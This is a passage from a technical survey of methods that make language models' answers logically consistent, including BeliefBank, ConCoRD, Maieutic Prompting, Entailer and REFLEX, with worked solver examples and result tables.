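Macaw's starting score in the table is less reliable than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues later tested the same size of Macaw on the released facts, with questions such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?", and measured an F1 of 83.1 before any correction. When they applied BeliefBank's rules with their own solver setup, F1 rose to 86.2. This is close to the original 85.8, but the gain is only 3 points instead of 16. The wording of the questions may account for much of the difference in starting scores. If so, a better prompt would have avoided many of the errors that the solver repaired in 2021.

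Mitchell and colleagues got an even higher F1 with rules that a second model estimated, so the overlap between the hand-collected rules and the labels cannot explain every gain on this dataset.

### Why the solver usually flipped the right answer

Nearly all of Macaw's mistakes were false facts that it accepted as true. It also accepted almost every true fact, so its recall was about 98%, but its precision was about 54%. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), who later trained the rules into the same model, put the share of true facts at about 10% in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*. At that rate, 1,000 facts would include 100 true ones, and Macaw would accept 98 of these along with about 83 false ones. It would answer about 91% of the questions correctly, but a program that always said "no" would get 90%, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here.

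Some of Macaw's false beliefs were bizarre, such as that a poodle is a plant and that "a poodle is a bathroom". Kassner and colleagues suggest that Macaw got the true facts right because its training text stated them many times, whereas people rarely write that a poodle is not a bathroom.

Exclusion rules work well on errors like these. Macaw answered, for example, that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. An exclusion rule forbids the combination, so the solver has to reject one of the two answers. Rejecting the plant answer would break several other rules, including the rule that trees are plants, because Macaw also answered that a pine is a tree. The solver correctly rejects the vertebrate answer instead, since doing so would break little.

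The high recall matters as much as the rules do. Because Macaw accepted nearly every true fact, the store almost always contained the correct classification of a pine, along with other true beliefs that supported it. The false beliefs had less support. In the three-statement sparrow example, by contrast, no other belief supported the belief that a sparrow is a bird, and the solver rejected it. A model that tended to deny true facts would give the solver much weaker evidence, and exclusion rules would not help, because they can only rule statements out.

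It is less clear why feedback works, since it only repeats answers the model has already given. Kassner and colleagues suggest that the context may direct the model's attention to a relevant fact, or that it may settle what a word means, as "a swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the paper, adds a third possible explanation. Most stored beliefs are negative, and the mere presence of "not" in the context might discourage false "yes" answers.

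A check in the final paper gives evidence against this last explanation. When the context consisted of random beliefs about other animals and plants, F1 ended at about 72, which Kassner and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the score without feedback. Most of those beliefs would also have been negative, so negation can account for only a small part of the 8.5 points gained from random beliefs about the animal being asked about.

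### How it went wrong

The solver's clearest failure came from the backward rules that led it to call a rat a cat. Such a rule can mislead the solver when its list of animals is incomplete. If the rule for tails names dogs, cats and several other animals but leaves out rats, a rat's tail counts as evidence that the rat is one of the listed animals.

Better weights would not necessarily prevent this. In the early draft, Kassner and colleagues gave each rule its own weight. Three people judged whether the rule held always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never, and their scores were averaged and rescaled. The same mistake about the rat still occurred. They note in the draft that raising the weight of the rule that cats are felines would fix only that case.

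Feedback can introduce errors that depend on the order of the questions. Without any context, Macaw answered correctly that a poodle is a dog. In one run, however, it had already answered, wrongly, that a poodle is not a mammal. The system supplied that answer as context for the question about dogs, and Macaw changed its answer to "no".

The two failures can reinforce each other. The solver treats every answer as separate evidence, but the model gave the second wrong answer about the poodle only because of the first. The solver therefore counts one mistake twice when it weighs these answers against the remaining beliefs. Feedback and constraint solving still did better together than either did alone, so helpful cases must have outnumbered cases like this.

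Some answers that break BeliefBank's rules may not contradict the model's own beliefs. Macaw said that a swallow is a fish, perhaps because its training text mentioned a fish called the black swallower. The rules come from people, and nobody tested whether Macaw accepted them. A model that calls a swallow both a bird and a fish contradicts itself only if it also holds that nothing can be both. *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models* (Kassner, 2025) therefore separates consistency with human-defined rules, which BeliefBank measures, from self-consistency, which is agreement with what the model itself accepts.

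### From animals and plants to ordinary questions

BeliefBank worked in a closed setting where the facts and rules used the same short sentences, so a program could match them word for word. Kassner and colleagues give a real conversation to show what a general system would have to handle. The model answered that oxygen is colorless, then that its color is blue. It also answered that plants produce oxygen, then that the gas plants produce is green.

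To find the conflict, a system would have to turn each question and answer into a statement and recognise that "the gas plants produce" is oxygen. It would also have to recognise when a belief meets the condition of a rule that uses different words. Kassner and colleagues suggest using a model trained to recognise entailment for this. The system would also need rules about gases, colors and everything else that people ask about. Kassner and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that people had to supply all of BeliefBank's rules. In the 2021 paper, they propose asking the language model for rules instead, with questions like "Do dogs have tails?" and "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" But those rules would be as unreliable as the model's other answers.

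## ConCoRD: correcting answers with rules estimated by an inference model

In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues introduced ConCoRD ("Consistency Correction through Relation Detection"), which replaces BeliefBank's hand-collected rules with rules estimated by a natural language inference (NLI) model. The NLI model takes the base model's answers in pairs and predicts whether one entails or contradicts the other. ConCoRD uses both models off the shelf, without changing their weights.

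### From questions to linked statements

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with two questions, "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" The base model's most likely answer to both is Tbilisi, which is right only for Georgia. ConCoRD takes several candidate answers to each question, in this case the two most likely, which for Afghanistan include Kabul. It rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 for each question.

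NLI models take full sentences as input, so a small language model next turns each question and candidate answer into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan". Mitchell and colleagues trained this converter on about 67,000 examples. It scored only 62.8% against the reference sentences on held-out examples, although some mismatches were trivial, such as a singular in place of a plural.

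ConCoRD then runs the NLI model on pairs of statements in both orders. For each pair, it keeps the most likely label and its probability, and it treats two statements that entail each other as equivalent. In the example, the NLI model labels "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" as contradicting "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia". The candidates and their links form a factor graph, and the RC2 solver searches for the best combination with exactly one answer per question. A yes/no question gives a single statement, which the solver can set to true or false.

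### Turning probabilities into costs

A candidate answer with probability p multiplies the score of a combination by

p / (1 − p) if the combination includes the answer, and 1 if it does not.

A relation that the NLI model reports with probability q multiplies the score by

1 if the combination respects the relation, and 1 − q if it breaks it.

The logarithms of the answer scores are the same log-odds weights as in the sparrow example, 2.20 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.20 for 0.55. The penalty for breaking a relation with probability 0.8 is −log 0.2, or 1.61.

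Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to Tbilisi and 0.45 to Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan, and 0.9 to Tbilisi and 0.1 to Batumi as the capital of Georgia. The NLI model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the contradiction between the two Tbilisi answers. ConCoRD selects whichever of the four possible combinations has the highest total.

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score of first answer | Score of second answer | Broken relation | Total |
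|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 0.20 | 2.20 | −1.61 | 0.79 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | −0.20 | 2.20 | 0 | **2.00** |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 0.20 | −2.20 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Kabul | Batumi | −0.20 | −2.20 | 0 | −2.40 |

Replacing Tbilisi with Kabul lowers the score by 0.40 but removes a conflict worth 1.61, so ConCoRD makes the change. The contradiction is evidence only against Tbilisi. ConCoRD selects Kabul because it was the base model's second choice, and it would also have selected a wrong city in that position.

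### The two settings and the entailment correction

Mitchell and colleagues could not know in advance which of the two models to trust more, so they added a setting β between 0 and 1. ConCoRD multiplies the answer scores by β and the relation penalties by 1 − β. At β = 1 it keeps the base model's answers, and at β = 0 it considers only consistency. In the example, ConCoRD switches to Kabul when β is below about 0.80. ConCoRD also ignores any relation whose probability is below a threshold, λ.

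The best values varied widely. On BeliefBank's facts, β was 0.75 for the smaller version of Macaw and 0.80 for the larger, with λ near 0.86. At that threshold, ConCoRD would have ignored the contradiction about Tbilisi. On general-knowledge questions with an added fact, β was only about 0.1, so the NLI model's judgments determined most of the answers. On questions about pictures, β mattered more than λ, because almost any λ worked well with a suitable β, but some values of β did not work well with any λ.

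The solver can also satisfy entailment rules by denying the belief they start from, because "if A then B" holds whenever A is false. Suppose a belief entails ten statements, each with probability 0.8, and the model accepts eight of them and rejects two. Keeping the belief breaks two rules and adds a penalty of 3.22, while denying it breaks none. Two rejected statements can therefore lead the solver to deny a belief even though the other eight agree with it.

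The entailment correction adds half the penalty for a broken rule whenever a rule holds but its two statements are not both true. Denying the belief now adds ten half-penalties, or 8.05 in total, so the rules favor keeping it. If all the entailments have equal confidence scores, this works as a majority vote, in which the rules support a belief as long as fewer than half of its consequences are false. The correction also creates a bias towards accepting statements, since two linked statements now receive a larger penalty when both are false than when both are true.

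The correction raised the larger Macaw model's F1 on BeliefBank's facts from 0.886 to 0.931, but raised the smaller model's by only half a percentage point. Mitchell and colleagues tested six combinations of models, of which five improved and one got slightly worse.

### Results on animals, plants and pictures

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank's facts with two sizes of Macaw, and on questions about pictures with two image models, LXMERT and ViLT. They also repeated the tests using only contradictions or only entailments, and retuned the settings each time.

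| Base model | Measure | Unaided | ConCoRD | Contradictions only | Entailments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | F1 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| Macaw-3B | F1 | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| LXMERT | accuracy | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.700 |
| ViLT | accuracy | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.800 |

The F1 scores are not comparable with those from the original BeliefBank experiments, where Macaw-Large started from 0.693, because the question wording differed and ConCoRD considers all the questions about one animal or plant together instead of in batches, as Kassner and colleagues did. When Calanzone and colleagues reran ConCoRD's published code in 2024, they got 0.91 for both F1 and consistency, close to the result in the ConCoRD paper.

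Both kinds of relation contributed, but how much each helped varied unpredictably between models. Contradictions gave Macaw-Large most of its improvement, and entailments alone left it slightly worse than with no correction. For Macaw-3B, most of the improvement came from entailments. The best NLI model also varied with the task. A version of the language model RoBERTa did best on BeliefBank's facts, and a version of another model, ALBERT, did best on general-knowledge questions. On BeliefBank's facts, Macaw-3B's F1 ranged from 0.892 to 0.931 depending on the NLI model. Even the worst choice improved on the base model, but a user would need labelled examples to find the best one.

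About seven in ten of ConCoRD's changes were improvements. With Macaw-3B, it changed 723 answers for the better and 277 for the worse, and the proportions were nearly the same for LXMERT and for the general-knowledge questions. The method helps on average, but a user who sees that it changed a particular answer has only moderate reason to trust the new one.

The visual question-answering test grouped related questions about the same image, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" ConCoRD chose between the model's two most likely answers to each question. This raised the share of groups with every question answered correctly from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT. Always choosing the best candidate would have given LXMERT an accuracy of 82.4%, so ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible gain in accuracy. In one failure, the right answer, "sheet",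 was not among the candidates. In another, the model assigned such high confidence to a wrong answer that ConCoRD changed a correct answer to be consistent with it.

### Why estimated rules beat the collected ones

ConCoRD achieved higher F1 with its estimated rules (0.914 for Macaw-Large and 0.931 for Macaw-3B) than with BeliefBank's hand-collected rules (0.862 and 0.905). This is surprising because the hand-collected rules overlap with the answer key. For Macaw-3B, the estimated rules also gave higher consistency (0.947 against 0.936), although the consistency score counts violations of the hand-collected rules.

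Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than rigidly following a fixed list. The collected rules apply to every animal in the same way, including the backward rules that led BeliefBank to call a rat a cat. The NLI model instead evaluates each pair of statements about a particular animal, and λ removes the doubtful links.

Coverage may also matter, since the collected rules link only about 1% of the possible ordered pairs of BeliefBank's 601 properties. Most of the remaining pairs are unrelated, but an NLI model can detect that a poodle cannot be both a dog and a river even if nobody wrote a rule about rivers. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

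The test also favored ConCoRD because its converter had been developed on the same wording. Half of BeliefBank's test facts were among the converter's training examples, and the other half were among its validation examples. On other subjects, the converter would probably give the NLI model clumsier sentences.

### Adding a new fact without retraining

ConCoRD can also use a fact that the base model never learned. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on 2,713 questions from Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions with source documents. For each question, three sizes of the language model T5 each proposed four answers from memory. ConCoRD then received a sentence from the source document with information about the answer, which it fixed as true. The NLI model compared this sentence with each candidate, and the solver chose the answer that fitted best.

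For example, when asked for Australia's first capital city, the base model gave Canberra as its top answer and Melbourne, Sydney and Inverell as alternatives. ConCoRD changed the answer to Melbourne based on the added sentence, which identified Melbourne as the initial capital after the federation of 1901.

| Base model | Unaided F1 | With the added sentence | Best possible with the same candidates |
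|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 |
| T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. The gains are small given that ConCoRD received a sentence chosen for its relevance to the answer. This is partly because of the candidates, as even choosing perfectly among them could raise T5-3B's F1 only to 0.423. But ConCoRD achieved only about a fifth of that gain, so the comparison between the sentence and the candidates must often have failed too. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the NLI models' training had not prepared them for such complex sentences.

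The scoring also undervalues some reasonable choices. For a question about when an embryo implants, the expected answer was around nine days after ovulation. The added sentence also gave a range of 6 to 12 days, which was one of the candidates but shares only the word "days" with the expected answer.

The test does not show whether a new fact corrects related answers, because ConCoRD handled each question separately. The edit is also temporary because the base model's weights stay the same. Without the added sentence, Canberra will again be its top answer. The unaided T5 models were not given that sentence, so the test also does not show whether putting it in front of the question, the usual way to give a current model new information, would have worked better.

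### False links between unrelated statements

The solver gets its rules from an NLI model, so the model's errors can produce wrong rules. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced many false contradictions to the way researchers build NLI training data in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. Annotators usually assume that both sentences describe the same situation. In one training example, the first sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called this a contradiction, which makes sense only if both events happen on the same road.

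To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues labelled 1,143 pairs of claims and Wikipedia sentences. A T5 model trained on five NLI datasets found 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of the contradictions it reported were real. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model from 2023, the figures were 59% and 37%. The test is deliberately hard because its pairs come from cases where another NLI model had reported a link even though the sentence was from the wrong Wikipedia page. Error rates on ordinary pairs should be lower.

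ConCoRD's tests mostly avoid this problem. The statements in each BeliefBank group are about one animal or plant, those in each picture group are about one image, and the added sentences come from the right document. A batch of questions about different people and places would be much riskier, because the assumption that they share a situation would often be false.

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) found in *FactReasoner* that replacing the NLI model with a large language model helps. Their system checks a long answer by splitting it into short statements, retrieving passages about them and linking statements and passages in a factor graph much like ConCoRD's. It gives each retrieved passage a high prior probability of being true (0.99 in their example) and each statement a prior of 0.5. It then calculates how probable each statement is, instead of searching for a single best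 combination.

Marinescu and colleagues tested the system on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with about 31 statements each. They first compared each statement only with the passages retrieved for it, and then with all the passages retrieved for the biography.

| Relation model | F1, own passages | F1, all passages | Contradicted statements, own passages | Contradicted statements, all passages |
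|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-based NLI model | 0.66 | 0.53 | 5 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1 | 2 |

The additional passages made the older model much worse, because it reported contradictions with about half of the statements in a typical biography. Llama, a general language model, used the same passages to find more support. The best method that only prompted Llama to check each statement reached 0.73, so the graph added to the gain from the stronger model.

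Large language models still label some unrelated sentences as related. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested several models on pairs of sentences about category theory, a branch of mathematics. Most recognized over 90% of the contradictions but did poorly on unrelated pairs. Llama 3 labelled 35% of those as contradictions. Since most pairs in a large batch are unrelated, even a low rate of such mistakes can give the solver more false rules than true ones.

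Designers can also limit the number of links. *ArbGraph* (2026) describes a system for long answers based on retrieved documents. The system links claims only if they are similar enough, and it caps the number of supporting links per claim. If the similarity threshold is too low, false links spread errors through the graph, and if it is too high, the system misses real conflicts. *FactCorrector* (2026) builds on FactReasoner's graph to correct long answers as well as score them.

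In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) present a program that chooses which of two sentences supplies the missing step in an argument, such as the step from a forecast of rain to taking an umbrella. The program translates the sentences into logical formulas, and an NLI model proposes links between their parts. To avoid relying on one set of links, the program tries many combinations, solves each with RC2 and averages the results.

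Averaging gave more correct choices on all five tasks than using only the most confident links. Much of the gain came from breaking ties, and it shrank to between 0.5 and 6 percentage points when ties received half credit. On every task, the NLI model did better without the solver, when it read the whole sentences and scored both options. On one task it was right 70% of the time, compared with 51% for the averaging method. The solver makes the reasoning visible, but here splitting the sentences into logical parts seems to have lost more information than the solver recovered.

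### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Comparing every pair takes much more computation as the number of statements grows. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, count 435 pairs for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. ConCoRD reads each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. BeliefBank has about 149 facts per animal or plant, so checking all of them would take about 22,000 comparisons for each animal or plant. The solver adds less than 4 milliseconds per question on average.

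Pairwise checks can also miss a conflict. For example, the claims "Ann or Bob has the key," "Ann does not have the key," and "Bob does not have the key" cannot all be true, but any two of them can.

In the sparrow example, "a sparrow is a bird", "all birds have feet" and "a sparrow has no feet" also conflict only as a group. ConCoRD can detect the conflict only if the NLI model already predicts that being a bird entails having feet. It then enforces the NLI model's prediction, whatever the base model answered about birds in general. This is a different goal from making the base model consistent with its own beliefs.

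He and colleagues instead use a language model to judge whether a set of claims can all be true together. If the model judges that they can't, the program repeatedly splits the set to find a small conflicting group, removes one claim from that group and checks again. If the model's judgements are always correct, the number needed to find one conflict grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

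In one test with sets of about 30 claims, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly for the largest consistent subset, and 97% with the search. On another set of claims, direct prompting worked slightly better. The planted conflicts in the first test were all between two claims, so a pairwise method could in principle have found them too. The experiments compare the search only with direct prompting, so they don't show how much it improves on pairwise checking.

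Another way to catch larger conflicts is to translate the answers into logic. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models case files, each with a set of premises and about five related questions. After each answer, the model wrote a formula stating what the answer committed it to. A solver then checked whether all the formulas so far could be true together with the premises. If they could not, the model received the conflicting group and revised its answer, changing earlier answers only if necessary.

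For DeepSeek-R1, the share of case files with a consistent set of answers rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Sampling 20 answers to each question and taking a majority vote gave 86% accuracy, but only 63% of the case files had consistent answers, because each question was voted on separately. Salla and colleagues also propose combining the two methods by discarding any sampled answer that conflicts with earlier ones before the vote. Like ConCoRD, the combined method can only choose among answers the model has already produced.

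## Belief graphs built from the model's own explanations

BeliefBank and ConCoRD compare answers to questions that somebody has already asked, so if the only question is whether spiders give live birth, they have nothing to compare the answer with. A program can get more statements to compare by asking the model for its reasons. When Kassner and colleagues asked their 2023 model why giraffes give live birth, it generated two reasons, that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. Each reason is a new statement that the program can ask the model about, and the step from the reasons to the conclusion is a new rule. The program can therefore build a belief graph from a single question, without anyone collecting rules in advance.

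The model's explanations may be unreliable too. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) read 100 answers that GPT-3 had given with explanations. In many cases, the explanation did not support the answer, or GPT-3 labelled its own explanation false when asked about it separately. GPT-3 also answered "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

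### Maieutic Prompting: reasons for both answers

Jung and colleagues named their method after Socrates' way of questioning people until their contradictions came out. The program gives GPT-3 a question with an answer attached, such as "War cannot have a tie? True, because", and GPT-3 completes the sentence with a reason, in this case that a war always has a victor and a loser. The program then does the same with "False, because". Prompting for both answers produces reasons that the model would not have generated when explaining only its preferred answer. Without prompting for both, accuracy on one test fell from 72.5% to 68.4%.

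Next, the program prompts GPT-3 to label each explanation and its negation as true or false. If GPT-3 labels one true and the other false, Jung and colleagues call the explanation "logically integral", and the program doesn't expand it further. If both get the same label, the program prompts GPT-3 for reasons for and against the explanation. The tree has at most two levels and 18 explanations. The program prunes any branch that ends in an explanation that is not logically integral.

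A weighted MaxSAT solver then chooses truth values for the whole tree. A statement at the end of a branch that GPT-3 accepts has the weight

(p − q) ÷ (p + q),

where p is the probability of "true" for the statement and q is the probability of "true" for its negation. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the weight is 0.6. Only statements at the ends of branches get such weights, so GPT-3's direct answer to the original question does not count as evidence. The rules come from an NLI model, which compares all pairs of statements in the tree. Each entailment or contradiction it finds has a weight of 1.

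Jung and colleagues tested the method on three sets of true/false questions about common sense and facts, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Direct answer | Majority vote over 20 explained answers | Maieutic Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| CREAK | 60.3% | 70.5% | 85.2% |

With one level of explanations in the tree, accuracy on Com2Sense was 61.3%, about the same as with majority voting. Adding a second level, which checks those explanations against further explanations, raised accuracy to 72.5%. A third level added nothing, partly because the explanations drifted off topic.

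The NLI model also contributed to the improvement. An earlier version took its rules from GPT-3 instead, weighting them based on how much more likely GPT-3 was to produce an explanation for one answer than for the other. That version scored 65.6% on Com2Sense. With the NLI model, however, the program enforces rules without checking them against GPT-3's own judgments. Each rule also has only one premise, so Maieutic Prompting cannot combine "a giraffe is a mammal" with "mammals give live birth" to conclude that giraffes give live birth.

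### Entailer: proofs that the model accepts

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, dealt with both problems. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters to do three things: write premises that would together entail a given statement, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. The program uses the second and third abilities to check the output of the first. It multiplies the results:

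proof score = (product of the premises' scores) × (score of the inference)

One example is the statement "A suit of armor conducts electricity". The model was unsure of this, but it was confident that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Suppose it scores the statement at 0.6, the premises at 0.98 and 0.97, and the inference at 0.95. The proof score is then 0.90, so the proof supports the statement more strongly than the direct answer does.

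The program then tries to prove each premise in the same way and keeps a proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct belief in the premise. For "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", the direct score is so high that a proof is unlikely to improve on it. The program builds a proof for each answer option and selects the option with the highest score.

Training the checks required examples of bad proofs. An early version of the model would "prove" almost anything, for instance that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Tafjord and colleagues had this version write proofs of wrong answers to science questions and paid people to mark which premises were false and which inferences were invalid.

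On two sets of science questions, Entailer's proofs gave the right answer 75.2% and 75.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% for direct answers. When the answers were correct, people judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, but in only 34% of the explanations from Macaw, BeliefBank's base model.

On the first set, the direct method got 51 questions right that the proofs got wrong. Since overall accuracy was the same, the proofs must also have corrected about as many of the direct method's wrong answers. A third of the 51 proof errors came from false beliefs, and almost half came from bad reasoning, often a "proof" that just restated the answer.

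Tafjord and colleagues call a proof "truthful" if the model believes everything in it, even if some of it is false. In a hypothetical dialogue, Entailer says that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. Copper is not magnetic, but the proof would still count as truthful, and a user could see at once which belief to correct.

However, Entailer does not check for contradictions, so it can accept one statement in a proof for option A and the opposite statement in a proof for option B.

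### How REFLEX builds a graph

REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the proofs for all the options into one graph and gives the graph to a MaxSAT solver. It uses Entailer's trained model as its base model and works through these steps:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement, which it treats as a hypothesis.
2. It asks the model whether the statement is true and records the answer with a confidence.
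3. It writes the statement's negation and links the two with an exclusive-or rule, meaning that exactly one of them should be true.
4. It asks the model for premises that entail the statement, then asks how confident the model is that they do. The premises and the statement form a new rule.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every premise and every negation until the graph is five levels deep. Working back from a conclusion to its premises in this way is known as backward chaining.
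6. It adds the multiple-choice rule, that at least one option must be true and preferably no more than one. The second part is only a preference because some questions have several valid answers.
7. It runs the RC2 solver on the whole graph and removes every rule that the solver's chosen truth values break.

Solving a graph of more than 350 nodes takes less than a millisecond, but building it takes several minutes if the program calls the model sequentially, or about ten seconds if it runs as many calls as possible in parallel.

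Because the model's raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, REFLEX rescales them before using them as weights. A raw confidence c becomes e^(9(c − 1)) for a statement and 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)) for a rule made from premises. A statement has a weight of 0.91 at a raw confidence of 0.99 and 0.41 at 0.9. A rule made from premises has weights of 0.71 and 0.03 at the same confidences. Such a rule has almost no influence unless the model is nearly certain of it, which protects the graph from some bad explanations. Each clause of an exclusive-or rule has a fixed weight of 1.1.

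### Heating ice

One test question is about what heating ice does. The options are that it changes the ice's chemical make-up, leaves a puddle, or makes the ice colder. The model labeled the correct option, "Heating ice will leave a puddle", as false.

When asked for premises that would entail that statement, the model generated two, that heating ice will cause it to melt and that melting ice will result in a puddle. When REFLEX queried the model, it accepted both premises and agreed that together they entail the statement. It had therefore accepted an argument but denied its conclusion. It also denied the conclusion's negation, "Heating ice will not leave a puddle".

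Kassner and colleagues do not list the confidences for this example, but assumed values can show how the solver works. Suppose the model labels the puddle statement false with confidence 0.6 and its negation false with 0.95, and labels each premise true with 0.98 and the rule true with 0.99. After rescaling, these judgments have weights of 0.03 for the puddle statement, 0.64 for its negation, 0.84 for each premise and 0.71 for the rule.

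If the puddle statement stays false, the solver must break the rule or reject a premise, which adds a penalty of at least 0.71. It must also accept the negation, for a penalty of 0.64, or break the exclusive-or rule, for a penalty of 1.1. The total penalty is at least 1.35. Changing the puddle statement to true removes both conflicts for a penalty of 0.03, so the solver changes it and REFLEX gives the correct answer.

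The model supported the premise "melting ice will result in a puddle" with two claims lower in the graph, that melting produces liquid water and that a puddle forms when liquid water gathers. Rejecting the premise would therefore have caused further conflicts.

For other questions, the solver corrected a supporting belief or rejected a rule that conflicted with firm beliefs. For example, the model rightly denied that a glass marble is the object most likely to float in water, although its other beliefs implied that it was the most likely. The solver kept the answer and flipped the weakest of those beliefs.

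### Better consistency, the same accuracy

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 339, 500 and 784 questions. They chose the settings using a separate set of EntailmentBank questions and kept the same settings for all three tests.

| Test | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
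| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the number of correct answers rose by only about two on the first test and five on the second, and fell by about two on the third. On the questions used to choose the settings, accuracy had risen from 78.6% to 81.8%, but most of that gain did not carry over to new questions.

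BeliefBank's solver improved accuracy because it enforced rules that people had checked and that had also produced most of the answer key. In REFLEX, the statements, confidences and rules all come from one model. If the model holds a false belief, its reasons for that belief may well be wrong in the same direction, and then making the belief and the reasons agree will not reveal the mistake.

Kassner and colleagues also left out each kind of rule in turn and measured consistency on the full graph. On the EntailmentBank development questions, the model alone scored 87.5% and the complete system 96.1%. The score was 90.4% without the exclusive-or rules, 93.8% without the rules made from explanations, and 95.8% without the multiple-choice rule. Much of the improvement came from the exclusive-or rules, which enforce the simplest kind of consistency, between the model's answers to a statement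 and to its negation.

To see what went wrong, Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered incorrectly. The two most common causes each applied to about 30% of them:

- **Missing rules.** Asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, the system chose a lung instead of the liver. It had not generated the rule that a person with two lungs can live without one.
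- **False beliefs.** The model firmly believed that river deltas are water reservoirs and that water reservoirs could always provide freshwater. The solver therefore changed a correct denial, and the system concluded that river deltas could always provide freshwater.

A solver cannot add a rule that the model never wrote, and it leaves a confident belief unchanged when nothing in the graph conflicts with it.

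Bad rules caused about 10% of the errors. In one such error, the model reasoned that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal. About another 10% came from ambiguous statements. For example, the model rejected "Mountain glaciers could always provide freshwater" because glaciers will not always exist, which is a defensible reading but not the expected one. The last 10% or so came from questions with more than one valid answer. For example, either oxygen or water could fill a beach ball.

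### What the explanations are faithful to

Language models often write their explanations after the fact, and these may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Kassner and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and they argue that REFLEX's explanations are faithful. Their claim is about the predictions of the whole system, which includes the language model, the graph and the solver. REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph, so the beliefs and rules in the graph determine the answer.

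Kassner and colleagues make no claim about the network's internal computation. The model's answer that heating ice will cause it to melt may depend on some representation of temperature or only on words that often occur together. The graph would look the same in both cases, because it contains only the answer and its confidence. An explanation based on the graph starts from the model's yes/no answers, so it cannot show how the model reached them.

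Entailer is faithful in the same limited sense, because it always selects the option with the highest-scoring proof. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that chose between the proof's answer and the direct answer based on confidence. For 16.8% of the questions in one set and 14.2% in the other, that version selected an answer other than the one with the best proof, so the proof did not explain the choice.

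Even a faithful explanation may be hard to follow. The two premises about melting give a reader good reason to expect a puddle, but the solver's decision depended on the total penalty across hundreds of statements. Kassner and colleagues found the graphs very useful for understanding the system's successes and failures, but did not test whether users would find them useful too.

### Graphs written by newer models

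Since 2024, researchers have had general-purpose models write the claims and links. They usually replace the MaxSAT solver with a formula that gives each claim a strength. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues had a model write a tree of arguments for and against a claim. A formula computes the strength of every argument, and the system accepts the claim if its final strength is at least 0.5. A user who disagrees can contest the arguments behind the decision. *MArgE* (2025) extends this method to arguments from several models.

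In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expand a statement into a tree of related claims, much as REFLEX does, but calculate the probability that the statement is true. Their method detected false statements 3% to 9% better than earlier methods. In *Theorem-of-Thought* (2025), three agents each produce a chain of reasoning, an NLI model scores the links between steps, and the system picks the chain with the best balance of high confidence and low uncertainty.

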